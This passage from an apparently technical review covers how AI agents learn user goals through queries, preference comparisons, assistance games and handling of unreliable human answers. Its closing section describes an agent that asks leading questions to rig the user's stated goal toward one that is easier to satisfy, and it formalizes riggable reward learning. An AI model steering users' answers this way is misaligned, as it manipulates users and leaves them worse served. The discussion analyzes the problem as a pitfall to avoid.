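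A user's general remarks can shorten the search, but the learner has to use them carefully. When it searched first among formulas that matched a correct remark, it needed 10% to 16% fewer labels. If the remark was wrong, the learner could settle on a wrong formula that happened to fit the labels, and its success rate fell to between 54% and 74%. When the learner used remarks only to decide which competing formulas to compare first, it needed almost as many labels as it did without remarks, but wrong remarks never prevented it from succeeding.

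The environment also limits what the learner can find out. In a taxi simulation, "reach the destination" and "pick up the passenger, then reach the destination" are equivalent, because the taxi can only complete a delivery after a pickup. The learner may return either one. An agent that later uses that formula in a different environment would need to ask again.

### Comparing sequences

Users can also say which of two sequences they prefer, as they can with robot trajectories. Hsiung and colleagues' REMAP algorithm adapts L* to use these preferences. It learns a reward machine, an automaton that gives a reward with each transition instead of only accepting or rejecting the whole sequence.

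REMAP fills the observation table with unknowns because a comparison doesn't give the value of either sequence. If the user likes two sequences equally, REMAP merges their unknowns into one; otherwise it records which unknown is larger. Once the table is closed and consistent, a constraint solver picks rewards that fit all the comparisons, and REMAP asks an equivalence query. REMAP needs more than comparisons from the user, who must also supply the correct reward for any counterexample.

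REMAP needs at most n + v − 1 equivalence queries for an automaton with n states and v possible rewards. Hsiung and colleagues tested it on 14 tasks in two grid worlds, such as fetching coffee and mail for an office, with 100 runs per task. With exact equivalence queries, it always learned the right automaton. It needed about 0.21 N ln N comparisons, where N is the number of different sequences in the table. For 1,000 sequences this is about 1,460 comparisons, while L* would need 1,000 membership queries. The simulated user answered with perfect consistency, but a real user would have stopped answering long before the end.

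Combining labeling and comparison questions may suit people better. *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte et al., 2023) cites earlier findings that people make fewer mistakes when comparing than when labeling, although each comparison gives less information. Its method assumes that a user never prefers an unacceptable sequence to an acceptable one. If the user prefers A to B, the agent can then rule out every candidate that accepts B and rejects A. The comparison doesn't show whether either sequence is acceptable, so the agent still needs some labels. The designer sets a penalty for each kind of question, and the agent weighs this against the share of candidates it expects to rule out. In tests on automata and a second class of specifications, extra comparisons replaced a substantial number of labels.

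### Planning with a learned specification

To plan for a learned automaton, the agent combines it with the MDP that describes the environment. Each state of the combined model is a pair (s, u), where s is the state of the environment and u is the state of the automaton. If δ is the automaton's transition function and L(s′) is the set of facts that are true in s′, then

$$T'\big((s',u') \mid (s,u),a\big) = \begin{cases} T(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } u' = \delta(u, L(s')) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

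The agent earns a reward if the run ends with the automaton in an accepting state. With a reward machine, it earns the reward assigned to each transition. As *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) notes, the reward then depends only on the current pair of environment state and automaton state, not the rest of the history. Ordinary planning methods, including the linear program for occupancy measures, therefore work again. The dinner automaton would turn an environment with 100 states into one with at most 400. The record of visited subgoals that Tulli and colleagues add to each state works the same way.

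The agent may still be unsure which formula is right. Shah, Li and Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, plan with a belief over several formulas and propose four criteria for choosing a run:

| Criterion | Preferred run |
| --- | --- |
| Most likely | One that satisfies the most probable formula |
| Maximum coverage | One that satisfies as many formulas as possible |
| Minimum regret | One that satisfies formulas with the highest total probability |
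| Chance constrained | As for minimum regret, but ignoring the least likely formulas, up to a total probability of δ |

Their "minimum regret" criterion maximizes the probability that the run is acceptable, so it differs from the minimax regret described earlier. Suppose three formulas have probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. One run satisfies only the first formula, and another satisfies only the second and third. The "most likely" criterion picks the first run, which is acceptable with probability 0.4. Maximum coverage and minimum regret pick the second, which is acceptable with probability 0.6.

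The planner has to track all the formulas at once. After each step, it rewrites each formula as the condition that the rest of the run must satisfy. For example, once the robot has set the table, the dinner rule reduces to F *serve*. In Shah and colleagues' example, two automata with four and three states have 12 combinations, but only five can occur. The number of combinations can still grow exponentially with the number of formulas.

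### Starting from demonstrations

The belief about the goal can come from watching the user. In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020), a robot learns to set a table from two demonstrations and a few questions. The candidate goals are LTL formulas that specify which conditions must always hold, which events must happen at some point, and in what order they must happen.

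If a demonstration satisfies two formulas, the robot counts it as stronger evidence for the stricter one, by a factor of two for each extra condition. This makes sense if the user could have acted differently, but it can mislead the robot when the user always does things the same way out of habit. After five demonstrations in which the plate happens to come before the bowl, the robot favors a formula that requires this order over the same formula without that requirement by 32 to 1.

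The robot tests such assumptions by performing the task and asking whether the result is acceptable. It picks the run whose probability of being acceptable is closest to 50%, which is also the run with the highest expected information gain if the user always answers correctly. Suppose the robot gives a probability of 0.3 to a formula that requires the plate before the bowl, and 0.7 to one that requires only the bowl. Both formulas forbid the fork. Without asking, the robot would always place the plate first, which satisfies both formulas but may be needlessly strict. To find out whether the plate is required, it places only the bowl. The user's answer gives 0.88 bits of information on average, whereas asking about the plate followed by the bowl would give none.

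In simulations with one to six questions, using 200 random tasks for each number of questions, this method came closer to the true formula than random questions or the same number of extra demonstrations. With extra demonstrations, the robot was about as confident but wrong more often.

The researchers also tested the method with 27 people, 15 in person and 12 by video. Each gave two demonstrations with five objects and answered three questions. The robot then set the table correctly in all three final attempts for every participant. It had ranked the exact formula first for only 16 of the 27, which shows that a robot can act correctly without having identified the goal. The experimenters told participants which arrangement to teach, so the study didn't test whether people can judge a task they have only a vague idea of. It also had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the choice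 of questions helped.

### Language models that answer for the user

A language model that has read the user's instructions could answer some of the membership queries. *L*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a robot on an 8 × 8 grid. The robot had to avoid lava, reach a charging tile, and dry off before charging if it got wet. In some tests, the user's description left out the drying rule, but two demonstrations implied it because the robot made a detour to dry off after slipping into the water.

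The learner queried a language model, Mixtral-8x7B, about whether particular sequences of tiles were acceptable, and the model could return "yes", "no" or "unsure". A second procedure proposed labels that would make the demonstrations less surprising. The learner then searched for a small automaton that fitted both the responses and the proposed labels, and repeated the process with up to 32 queries per round.

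The learner never found an automaton that scored as well as the true one without querying the model, but with queries it found exactly the right automaton in many runs. Even when the description included all the rules, the learner needed 5 to 15 rounds of analyzing the demonstrations. Letting the model answer "unsure" helped, since it otherwise tended to give unfounded answers. Comparing candidates did at least as well as L*. L* has to fill every entry in its table, so it queried many sequences that hardly mattered, and it had to record "unsure" as "no".

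These results come from a single small task and a model much weaker than current ones. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes about the rules in the description, and might use common sense to infer a rule like drying off. Learning an unusual preference that the user hadn't mentioned would still require asking the user.

Language models can also write the whole specification. When Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues asked for a complete automaton, the result had little to do with the task. *ARM-FM* (2025) reports better results with newer models. One model writes a reward machine from a description of the task, another criticizes it, and they repeat this until the machine is good enough. A person can then approve the machine or correct it, and approving it amounts to answering an equivalence query. Each state has a plain-language label that makes the machine easier to read, but the person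 still has to notice what is missing.

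## Deciding when to ask and when to act

Most of the methods so far separate asking from acting. The agent asks until it knows enough, makes a plan and carries it out. But an agent can also start on a task while unsure of the goal, and ask only when it needs the answer. To plan this way, it has to treat asking as another possible action and compare it with helping or waiting at each step.

### The hidden-goal MDP

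Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2007), modeled an assistant as the agent in a POMDP, an MDP whose state the agent can't fully see. In a longer version from 2014, they call the model a hidden-goal MDP. The agent sees the state of the world and everything the user does, but not the user's goal, which comes from a known list and stays the same throughout the task. The agent and the user take turns, and on its turn the agent can help or do nothing. It could also ask a question, although none of the experiments included this option.

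The agent applies Bayes' rule to the user's actions as well as to their answers, so it can combine what it sees with what it hears. The value of being in state s with belief P is

$$V^*(s,P) = \max_a \sum_g P(g)\Big[r_g(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s',o} \Pr(s',o \mid s,a,g)\,V^*(s',P_o)\Big]$$

Here a is any action, including a question, o is what the user then says or does, and P_o is the belief after observing o. Carrying out a plan ended the process in Boutilier's version, but in this one the agent can work for a while, learn by watching, and ask later.

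### Shared steps first

Suppose a robot is helping a user cook dinner, and the user is equally likely to want soup or curry. Both recipes start with the same three steps and then differ. A wrong guess at that point wastes food and carries a penalty of 10. A question interrupts the user and carries a penalty of 2, and each step the robot spends idle carries a penalty of 1. During each step, there is a 25% chance that the user takes out an ingredient that reveals the dish. The probability that the robot is still unsure after the three shared steps is therefore 0.75³, or about 0.42.

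| Strategy | Expected extra cost |
| --- | --- |
| Ask before starting | 2.0 |
| Do the shared steps, then guess if still unsure | 2.1 |
| Do the shared steps, then watch until the user reveals the dish | 1.7 |
| Do the shared steps, then ask if still unsure | 0.8 |

The robot should start cooking and ask which dish the user wants only if it still doesn't know when the recipes diverge. Waiting lowers the expected cost only because the user might reveal the dish before then. If the user never revealed anything, asking at the start and asking later would both cost 2.

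Solving the equation above exactly is usually too slow, so Fern and colleagues use an approximation called QMDP. It assumes that the agent will learn the goal right after its next action, whatever that action is. For each possible action, it calculates how good the action would be under each goal and averages the results over the agent's belief. Once the robot has finished the shared steps, QMDP assigns a penalty of 1 to waiting, 2 to asking and 5 to guessing. The robot therefore waits, and it makes the same choice at each later step, so it will wait forever if the user is standing back to let it cook.

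QMDP handles some kinds of uncertainty well. In an example from *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024), the fastest plan for the most likely goal makes another goal unreachable. An agent that picks one goal at random from its belief and follows the best plan for it may make the other unreachable, while QMDP keeps both likely goals within reach.

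### When offering help is enough

Sometimes the agent can find out the goal by trying to help. Fern and colleagues analyze a restricted model in which the user accepts any help that suits their goal and can ignore the rest without penalty. A computer that suggests folders when someone saves a file is roughly in this position. The agent offers the help most likely to suit the goal. If the user does something else, the agent can rule out goals that held at least half of the remaining probability. The expected number of rejected offers is therefore at most the entropy of the initial belief, or about 10 for a thousand equally likely goals. This is the same halving argument as for yes-or-no questions.

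Twelve computer science students tested two full assistants. In one game, the student walked through a grid of rooms to fetch something, and the assistant tried to open the right doors. It saved 51% or 55% of the student's actions, depending on the version. Opening doors at random would have saved about 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%. In a cooking game with eight recipes, the savings were 54% and 64%. The assistants did this without asking questions, because they could infer a lot about the goal from each student's first few moves. The results would probably be worse in tasks where users with different goals start the same way.

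### Assistance games

In a hidden-goal MDP, the user is part of the environment and follows a fixed policy. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead treats the user as a second player. In its model, now usually called an assistance game, the user and the agent share a reward function that only the user knows. This gives the user a reason to teach and the agent a reason to learn, although neither teaching nor learning is a goal in itself.

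In their example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and only the person knows θ. The person goes first and can make two items in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more:

| Person makes | Robot then makes | Total value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 46.92 |
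| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 |

Someone working alone would make two staples, which are worth 0.02 more than one of each. But the robot would infer from this that the person has little use for paperclips. In the optimal solution, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 to 0.55). An agent that assumes its user is only trying to do the job as well as possible can therefore misread a user who is trying to teach it.

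The model also supports the argument Rohin Shah and colleagues made in 2020 for planning questions and actions together. An agent that plans this way can still learn the goal first and act afterward, but it can also choose other policies, such as starting with the shared steps. If its models are right and it can find the best policy, it can't do worse than an agent that always learns the goal first. In the dinner example, planning together reduces the extra cost from 2 to 0.8.

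### What joint planning requires

The argument depends on both conditions, and neither is easy to meet. Fern and colleagues prove that finding a good policy for a hidden-goal MDP is PSPACE-complete, even if the outcome of every action is certain. The hard cases in their proof are unusual, since the assistant can't infer anything about the goal from the user's actions until it is too late to help. Ordinary cases can still be slow to compute. In simulations of the door game, looking three steps ahead raised the savings from 54% to 62% but increased the time per action from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds.

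In an assistance game, the agent has to find a policy for the user as well as for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the problem still reduces to a POMDP for a single decision-maker, with one hidden state for each combination of world state and reward function. This makes it much easier than the general problem of coordinating two players with private information. But the solution is a pair of policies, and the user may not follow theirs. If several pairs are equally good, the agent and the user could also choose policies from different pairs.

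The agent's conclusions also depend on the accuracy of its model of the user. As *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out, what the agent learns from an action depends on the user's whole policy, since the action is evidence only in comparison with what the user would have done under other goals. A wrong model can lead the agent to ask at the wrong time. If the robot in the kitchen thought that the user had a 60% chance of revealing the dish at each step, it would expect to wait only 1.7 steps after the shared ones, so it would watch instead of asking. If the real chance were 10%, it would wait 10 steps on average.

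Other assumptions can fail too. Fern and colleagues' agent needs a list of possible goals from its designer and can't add to it. The user may also not know the goal yet. *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper* discusses a simple assistance game in which the user is still learning which options they like, so the agent can't treat each choice as a sign of a settled preference.

### Scaling up to Minecraft

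For years, researchers solved assistance games only in small worlds with a handful of possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to help people build houses in Minecraft without telling it what the house should look like. The space was 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

They first tried PPO, a standard method of learning by trial and error. The agent learned to do almost nothing, because most of its early attempts to place a block were wrong and lost it points. Even with several adjustments, it built at most 7% of the house.

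AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. A neural network uses the history so far to predict which type of block belongs in each position. With 1,100 positions and 10 types, this requires 11,000 probabilities instead of a list of 10⁴⁰⁰ goals. The network also predicts the user's next action. A search program, adapted from the AlphaZero system for chess and Go, uses these predictions to simulate the possible results of each action the agent could take. The network then learns from the results of the search. After training, the network did as well without the search as with it.

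The agent trained with a simulated user, so its quality depended on the simulation. Laidlaw and colleagues compared several kinds, using recordings of five people:

| Simulated user | Error in predicting people's actions | House finished after 10 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximizes reward (PPO) | 12.2 | 99% |
| Imitates people | 1.9 | 41% |
| Imitates people and plans ahead | 2.0 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

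The reward maximizer was far too good at building to stand in for a person. The imitator chose humanlike actions, but its small mistakes added up. Adding planning to imitation gave realistic speed with little loss of accuracy, and generally produced the best assistants.

With this simulated user, the AssistanceZero agent built 26% of the house and reduced the user's actions from 245 to 179. An agent trained to imitate a human assistant, which is closer to how companies first train chatbots, built 3% and reduced the user's actions only to 241. In a study with real people, participants rated the AssistanceZero agent 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitator 1.7, and an expert human assistant 4.0. If a participant removed a block from a wall that was too high, the AssistanceZero agent could infer the right height and remove the other extra blocks.

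The agent had no way to ask a question, so it learned only from what people built and corrected. The participants also knew exactly which house they wanted, and built the same one five times. The study therefore shows that an agent can handle a huge number of possible goals, but it doesn't show whether the agent would choose good moments to ask. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models the same way, with chat messages as the actions. They expect such a model to ask clarifying questions, because understanding the task better would earn it more reward.

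*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how a user and an agent can learn to cooperate over many interactions. The user can see something about the world that the agent can't, and the agent sees only the user's actions. The paper presents the first efficient algorithms that provably learn to play such repeated games well, measured against the best pair of policies in hindsight. It also notes that finding the best pair remains intractable for games in general, even when both players want the same thing.

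### What to do while waiting for an answer

So far, the user has answered at once. In practice, they may be busy, and the agent has to decide what to do in the meantime. Cohn, Durfee and Singh, in *Planning Delayed-Response Queries and Transient Policies under Reward Uncertainty* (2012), show that this decision and the choice of question depend on each other. If the agent asks question q and follows policy π until the answer arrives after τ steps, the expected value is

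$$-c(q) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t\,\bar r(s_t,a_t)\Big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\gamma^{\tau}\sum_{a} P(a \mid q)\,V^*(s_\tau;P_a)\Big]$$

The first term is the penalty for asking the question. The second is the mean reward, r̄, that the agent collects while it waits for the answer. The third is the value of the best plan after the answer, averaged over the possible answers a. That plan starts from wherever the agent is when the answer arrives, so an answer is worth little if the agent has already done what it was asking about.

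Suppose the answer in the dinner example now takes two steps to arrive. The robot should ask after the first shared step if it is still unsure, so the answer arrives just as the recipes diverge. The average cost is then 1.50, compared with 2 for asking at the start and 1.58 for asking after all three shared steps. If the answer takes three steps, the robot does best to watch and not ask, at an average cost of 1.69. The delay can also change which question is best. If the robot is about to chop the onions and doesn't know how finely, an instant answer might be useful, but an answer two steps later would come too late.

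For each possible question, Cohn and colleagues' algorithm finds the best policy to follow while waiting, treating the third term as a reward the agent collects when the answer arrives. It then picks the best combination of question and policy. It plans only one question ahead and repeats the calculation after each answer.

They tested it on a simulated task in which an agent built a machine from three components and chose one of three types for each. Each component took two steps, and the agent couldn't change its choice afterward. The agent could ask one question at the start, and the answer arrived two steps later. These were the results over 180 trials, from best to worst:

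1. Choose the question and the waiting policy together.
2. Follow the original plan while waiting, and choose the best question for that.
3. Don't ask.
4. Do nothing while waiting, and choose the best question for that.

The first agent asked about a component it was unsure of and meanwhile configured one it was more sure of. The second worked through the components in a fixed order, so it sometimes had to pass up the most useful question because the answer would have come too late. The fourth did worse than not asking because of its idle time. Each step carried a penalty of 0.2, and with a discount factor of 0.9, two idle steps also reduced the value of everything that followed by 19%. If delays had been penalized less, doing nothing would have looked better.

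The calculation requires a plan for every belief that an answer could lead to, and there were 382 such beliefs. Many were nearly the same, so Cohn and colleagues grouped them into 20 clusters and made one plan for each cluster. This gave almost the same results in about 30% of the time.

If the user will eventually explain the whole goal, the agent can focus on keeping its options open until then. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) studies an assistance game in which the user reveals the complete reward function in a single turn. The best policy in this game balances the reward the agent expects now against its ability to do well under many possible reward functions later.

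### Asking during the search for a plan

An agent can also ask while it is still planning. Das, Doppa and colleagues (2018), in *Preference-Guided Planning*, use a planner that breaks a large task into smaller ones until each is a single action. Building a house, for example, becomes laying the foundation, putting up the walls and adding the roof. There is often more than one way to break up a task, and the planner asks an expert when it can't tell which is better.

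For each option, the planner simulates the next few stages and computes the score

$$\frac{1}{D} + \frac{1}{L} + A$$

where L is the length of the plan so far and D is the number of goal conditions still unmet. A is the number of the expert's earlier preferences that favor the option, minus the number that oppose it. (The published extended abstract adds D and L themselves, which would favor longer plans and appears to be a slip.) The planner turns the scores into probabilities with the Boltzmann formula and asks the expert if their entropy is above 0.5.

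If two options have the same score, each has a probability of 50%. The entropy, using natural logarithms, is 0.69, so the planner asks the expert. If the expert prefers one option and advises against the other, their scores differ by 2. The preferred option's probability rises to 88% and the entropy falls to 0.37, so the planner can continue. The expert can also answer with a general rule, such as "if there is room on the table, put blocks there instead of stacking them," which the planner applies wherever it fits.

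Das and colleagues tested the planner in 12 domains, with a limit of 10 minutes for each problem. In every domain, it solved a larger share of problems than planners that received all their advice in advance, asked at random moments, or had no advice. Its plans were the shortest on average. The preferences it asked for changed the outcome of 87% of the decisions they applied to, compared with 77% for advice given in advance. The gap was 21 percentage points in the card game Freecell but only 1 point in three other domains. The planner got 80% of its advice in the first 60% of the planning depth, when a choice can still affect much of the plan.

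The researchers acted as the experts, so the experts knew the planner well. Their advice was also about how to reach a known goal efficiently, not what the goal was. A planner could use the same trigger to ask about the goal. But like information gain, the trigger doesn't measure whether the answer matters, so the planner would also interrupt the expert to ask which of two equally good options to choose.

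In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023), a robot carrying out a task asks the user to choose between two actions and can use the answer immediately. It decides both what to ask and when, so that it asks only occasionally.

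## When answers mislead the agent

An agent that asks at the right moment must still interpret the answer correctly. Most experiments have used simulated users who answered without mistakes, chose from the options the agent assumed, and wanted something on the agent's list of candidate goals. Real users may do none of these things, and the way an agent asks can change their answers.

### A single wrong answer

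Suppose the travel program's user has goal 1, which includes being able to cancel. The program starts with four equally likely goals and asks "Goal 1 or not?" The user misreads the question and says "not". The program then checks the answer by rewording the question, and the user answers correctly from then on.

| Answers so far | Probability of goal 1, assuming no mistakes | Probability of goal 1, assuming one mistake in ten |
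| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 25% | 25% |
| One wrong | 0% | 3.6% |
| One wrong, one right | Undefined | 25% |
| One wrong, two right | Undefined | 75% |
| One wrong, three right | Undefined | 96% |

If the program assumes that users never err, the first right answer contradicts the wrong one, and Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero. If the program allows for mistakes, the first right answer cancels the wrong one and the next two make goal 1 very likely.

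This helps only if the program asks again. After the wrong answer, it ranks the nonrefundable ticket higher whether it assumes an error rate of 10% or 1%, and that ticket is 32 points worse for this user. A second question has an EVOI of 0.26 if the assumed rate is 10%, but only 0.03 if it is 1%. If the penalty for asking is 0.1, the program that assumes 1% buys the wrong ticket without asking again.

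Asking a question again also corrects only the mistakes that the user doesn't repeat. Someone who thinks a "flexible" ticket is one with a choice of seats will give the same wrong answer every time, and the program's confidence in that answer will increase each time.

### Trusting the user too much

The same asymmetry appears in the Boltzmann model. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* shows that when a user picks an option Δ points worse than the best one, the probability of that choice under the true goal is at most e^(−βΔ), where β is the rationality coefficient. For a 1-point mistake, this limit is 0.37 when β is 1 and 0.007 when β is 5. An agent that sets β too high can therefore almost rule out the true goal after one mistake, while one that sets it too low mainly learns more slowly, because it gives each answer little weight. The paper recommends erring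 on the low side.

A better solution is to measure β. The researchers gave people a made-up goal, collected their answers, and found the β that best explained them. They tried this with seven people, who answered comparison questions and demonstrated routes using deliberately slippery controls. Measuring β improved what the agent learned from the demonstrations but made little difference for the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the agent could choose between the two types of question, because measuring β showed which type was more reliable. Seven people is a very small sample, though, and users may answer less carefully about a made-up goal than about their own.

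A measured β can partly make up for errors that aren't random. In simulations, it helped when the user was short-sighted or paid too much attention to extreme moments, but not when the user was too optimistic about what would happen.

### How consistent people are

*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of survey answers from over 2,000 people, gives a rough idea of how often people contradict themselves. Participants repeated 17 tasks with an average consistency of 82%. A yes-or-no question with a 10% error rate would give the same figure, since both answers would be right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time. However, the tasks weren't all yes-or-no questions, and the figure misses any mistake that people made twice.

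People answer less consistently when they barely prefer one option, which fits the Boltzmann model. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot responses again after three days. They were less consistent on pairs where they had called one response "slightly better" than on pairs where they had called one "much better", so the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" pairs.

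Some answers may not reflect any preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or formed an opinion on the spot. They examined two datasets of people's judgments of AI responses. Excluding the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts, though removing any group of raters would change some verdicts, so this figure isn't a count of wrong labels. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably do have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. A traveler choosing their own ticket is likely to see a clearly better option more often than a rater judging responses to a stranger's prompt.

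One suggested way to check for consistency is to repeat some questions later, with different wording and in a different order. But consistent answers can still mislead the agent. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can be consistent while answering different questions.

An agent that records an answer wrongly also can't count on the user to catch the error when it reads the answer back. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people chose between pairs of AI responses, and the researchers sometimes swapped the chosen response for the rejected one. People missed 91% of the 200 swaps. They had no personal stake in these texts, and the figure was lower, though still 67%, in an earlier study of moral attitudes.

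### Options the user never had

A choice also depends on what the user was choosing from. Suppose the travel program offers a train, a bus and a flight, but the user's phone shows only the bus and the flight. The user picks the bus. The program has two equally likely candidate goals, which differ only in how much the user likes trains:

| Goal | Train | Bus | Flight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likes trains | 10 | 3 | 1 |
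| Dislikes trains | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The phone displayed only the bus and the flight, and the user picked the bus as the less bad option. If the program knew which options were displayed, its belief that the user likes trains would stay at 50%, since both goals favor the bus over the flight equally. If it thinks the user turned down the train, that probability falls to 0.1% (with β = 1).

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies this kind of mistake. In its example, a shopper notices only the peanuts in flashy packaging and buys them. A robot that assumes the shopper also saw the cheaper, larger pack concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging and paying more.

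They tested five versions of the mistake with simulated demonstrations on grids that contained lava, with 24 trials of each. Reaching the goal was worth 2 points. The regret below is the loss compared with a robot that knew the user's real options, so a negative figure means that the mistake helped:

| Options the robot assumes | Did the user have the best option? | Average regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
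| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every case, so most mistakes didn't change what the robot did. The high average in the last row comes from a few large losses, the worst of which was 24.7 points. If the robot overlooks the options the user rejected and wrongly assumes the user had better ones, the user's choice can look like the worst available. The robot then learns the opposite of what the user wants, for example that the user wants to spend as long as possible in the lava.

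Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, which makes that last case less likely. But in the peanut example, the robot errs by assuming too many. It made the same mistake in a separate test, where the user considered only routes that ended at the goal, and the robot lost 0.67 points by assuming they had considered others.

An agent that asks questions has an advantage here, because it can display the options and record what it displayed. It should also offer "none of these" as an option, so that it doesn't mistake a reluctant choice for approval.

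### Goals missing from the list

Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with each other. If none of them is right, the agent can still become almost certain of one.

Suppose the program assigns equal probability to a traveler wanting the cheapest trip or the fastest one, and assumes that one answer in ten is a mistake. The traveler actually wants the fewest changes. Over ten questions that separate the two candidates, six answers happen to favor "fastest" and four favor "cheapest". The probability the program assigns to "fastest" rises to 98.8%. But if "fastest" were the goal, four of the ten answers would be mistakes, and the chance of four or more mistakes is only about 1.3%.

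The program can detect this by adding a "something else" candidate, under which both answers are equally likely. If "something else" starts at 5%, the ten answers raise it to 66%, while "fastest" ends at 34%. The program should then ask an open question or hand the decision back.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, applied this idea to people who correct a robot arm by pushing it. In their example, a person pushes the arm away from their body, but the robot has no feature for distance from people. The push also happens to lower the arm, so the robot learns to stay close to the table. A person who wanted that would have pushed straight down. The robot therefore compares the actual push, u, with the smallest push, u*, that would have had the same effect on the features it knows:

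$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\left(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)}$$

Here k is the number of joints, which is 7 for this arm. If the squared size of the push is 10 and the smallest would have been 9, the estimate is 3.5. If the smallest would have been 3, the estimate is 0.5. A low estimate suggests that the person was correcting something else, so the robot changes its goal less or not at all.

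In a study with 12 people, this robot learned fewer unintended lessons than one that treated every push as relevant, and participants noticed the difference. When people corrected a feature already in the robot's model, there was no significant difference between the two robots. The method can't identify the missing goal, and it may treat a clumsy push as irrelevant. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) extends the method to demonstrations. When the robot's candidates included the true goal, 10 of 12 demonstrations fitted well but the other two did not, which suggests that a poor fit doesn't prove a goal is missing.

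The program also can't use poor fit to detect a missing goal that never affected the answers. If every trip it offered had one change, the traveler's answers would fit "fastest" or "cheapest" even if the traveler also cared about the number of changes.

### Wording, order and fatigue

The answer to even a well-chosen question can depend on how the agent words it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with short clips of a delivery vehicle. Under the usual response model, people prefer the clip with more reward, but they may instead prefer the clip that shows better decisions. These can be different clips, because a vehicle that picks up a coin while driving away from its destination can earn more during the clip than one that drives straight there.

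The researchers asked one group which path they preferred, a second which path had "better immediate outcomes" and a third which path reflected "better decision-making". The "outcomes" wording moved answers slightly toward the usual model. The "decision-making" wording had an effect too small to rule out chance with nine people per group. In a second test, which included random events, a question meant to draw attention to expected results instead moved answers toward judging the quality of decisions. Designers therefore need to test a new wording on people before relying on it.

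Training people to judge clips by a particular rule had a larger effect, but it took effort. When people learned a rule in one game and then tried to apply it in another, only the simpler rule carried over. Those who had learned the harder rule reported more trouble staying focused.

The order of questions can matter too. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey that asked about AI in workplaces, policing and warfare in random order. Support for government authority was stronger for topics that came second or third than for those that came first, while views on the importance of safety didn't change significantly. Practice can also make people more consistent. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025), people made 22 risky choices, and their score on a consistency scale with a maximum of 1 rose from 0.967 in the first half to 0.981 in the second. But their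 preferences differed between the halves, so an agent that combined all the answers would average two slightly different sets of preferences.

Fatigue limits how many questions an agent can ask. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) tested ways of teaching an assistive robot for people with paralysis. Participants who compared pairs of options completed about 41 comparisons in 30 minutes and became severely tired. At that pace, the 1,460 comparisons that REMAP needed for a table of 1,000 sequences would take almost 18 hours. Choosing better questions can reduce the effort somewhat. Participants in *CRED*'s user study reported a median mental workload of 1.83, compared with 2.67 and 2.33 for two other ways of choosing questions.

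### Questions with a convenient answer

An agent that knows how wording affects answers could use this to get the answer it wants. Suppose the travel program treats whatever the user says as the true goal, and measures its success by that goal. It can ask neutrally whether the user needs to be able to cancel, or it can ask, "You won't need to cancel, will you?" Everyone who doesn't need to cancel agrees with the leading question, and so do 60% of those who do:

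| | Neutral question | Leading question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users recorded as not needing to cancel | 75% | 90% |
| Average value according to their answers | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Average value to the users | 8.0 | 3.2 |

The program prefers the leading question because a goal that allows the cheap ticket is easier to satisfy. If it had an accurate response model and aimed for the true goal, it would calculate the 3.2 itself and ask the neutral question.

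Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give precise definitions of this problem. Let h be everything the agent does and observes, and P(r | h) the probability that it then assigns to reward function r. The learning process is unriggable if the expected reward function

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_r P(r \mid h)\, r$$

is the same for every policy π, and if this remains true at every later point. Otherwise it is riggable, meaning that the agent can push the result in a direction it prefers. A stricter condition is that the process is uninfluenceable:

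$$P(r \mid h) = \sum_w P(r \mid w)\,P(w \mid h)$$

Here w is a possible state of the world. The goal depends only on facts about the world, and the agent's questions can only reveal those facts.

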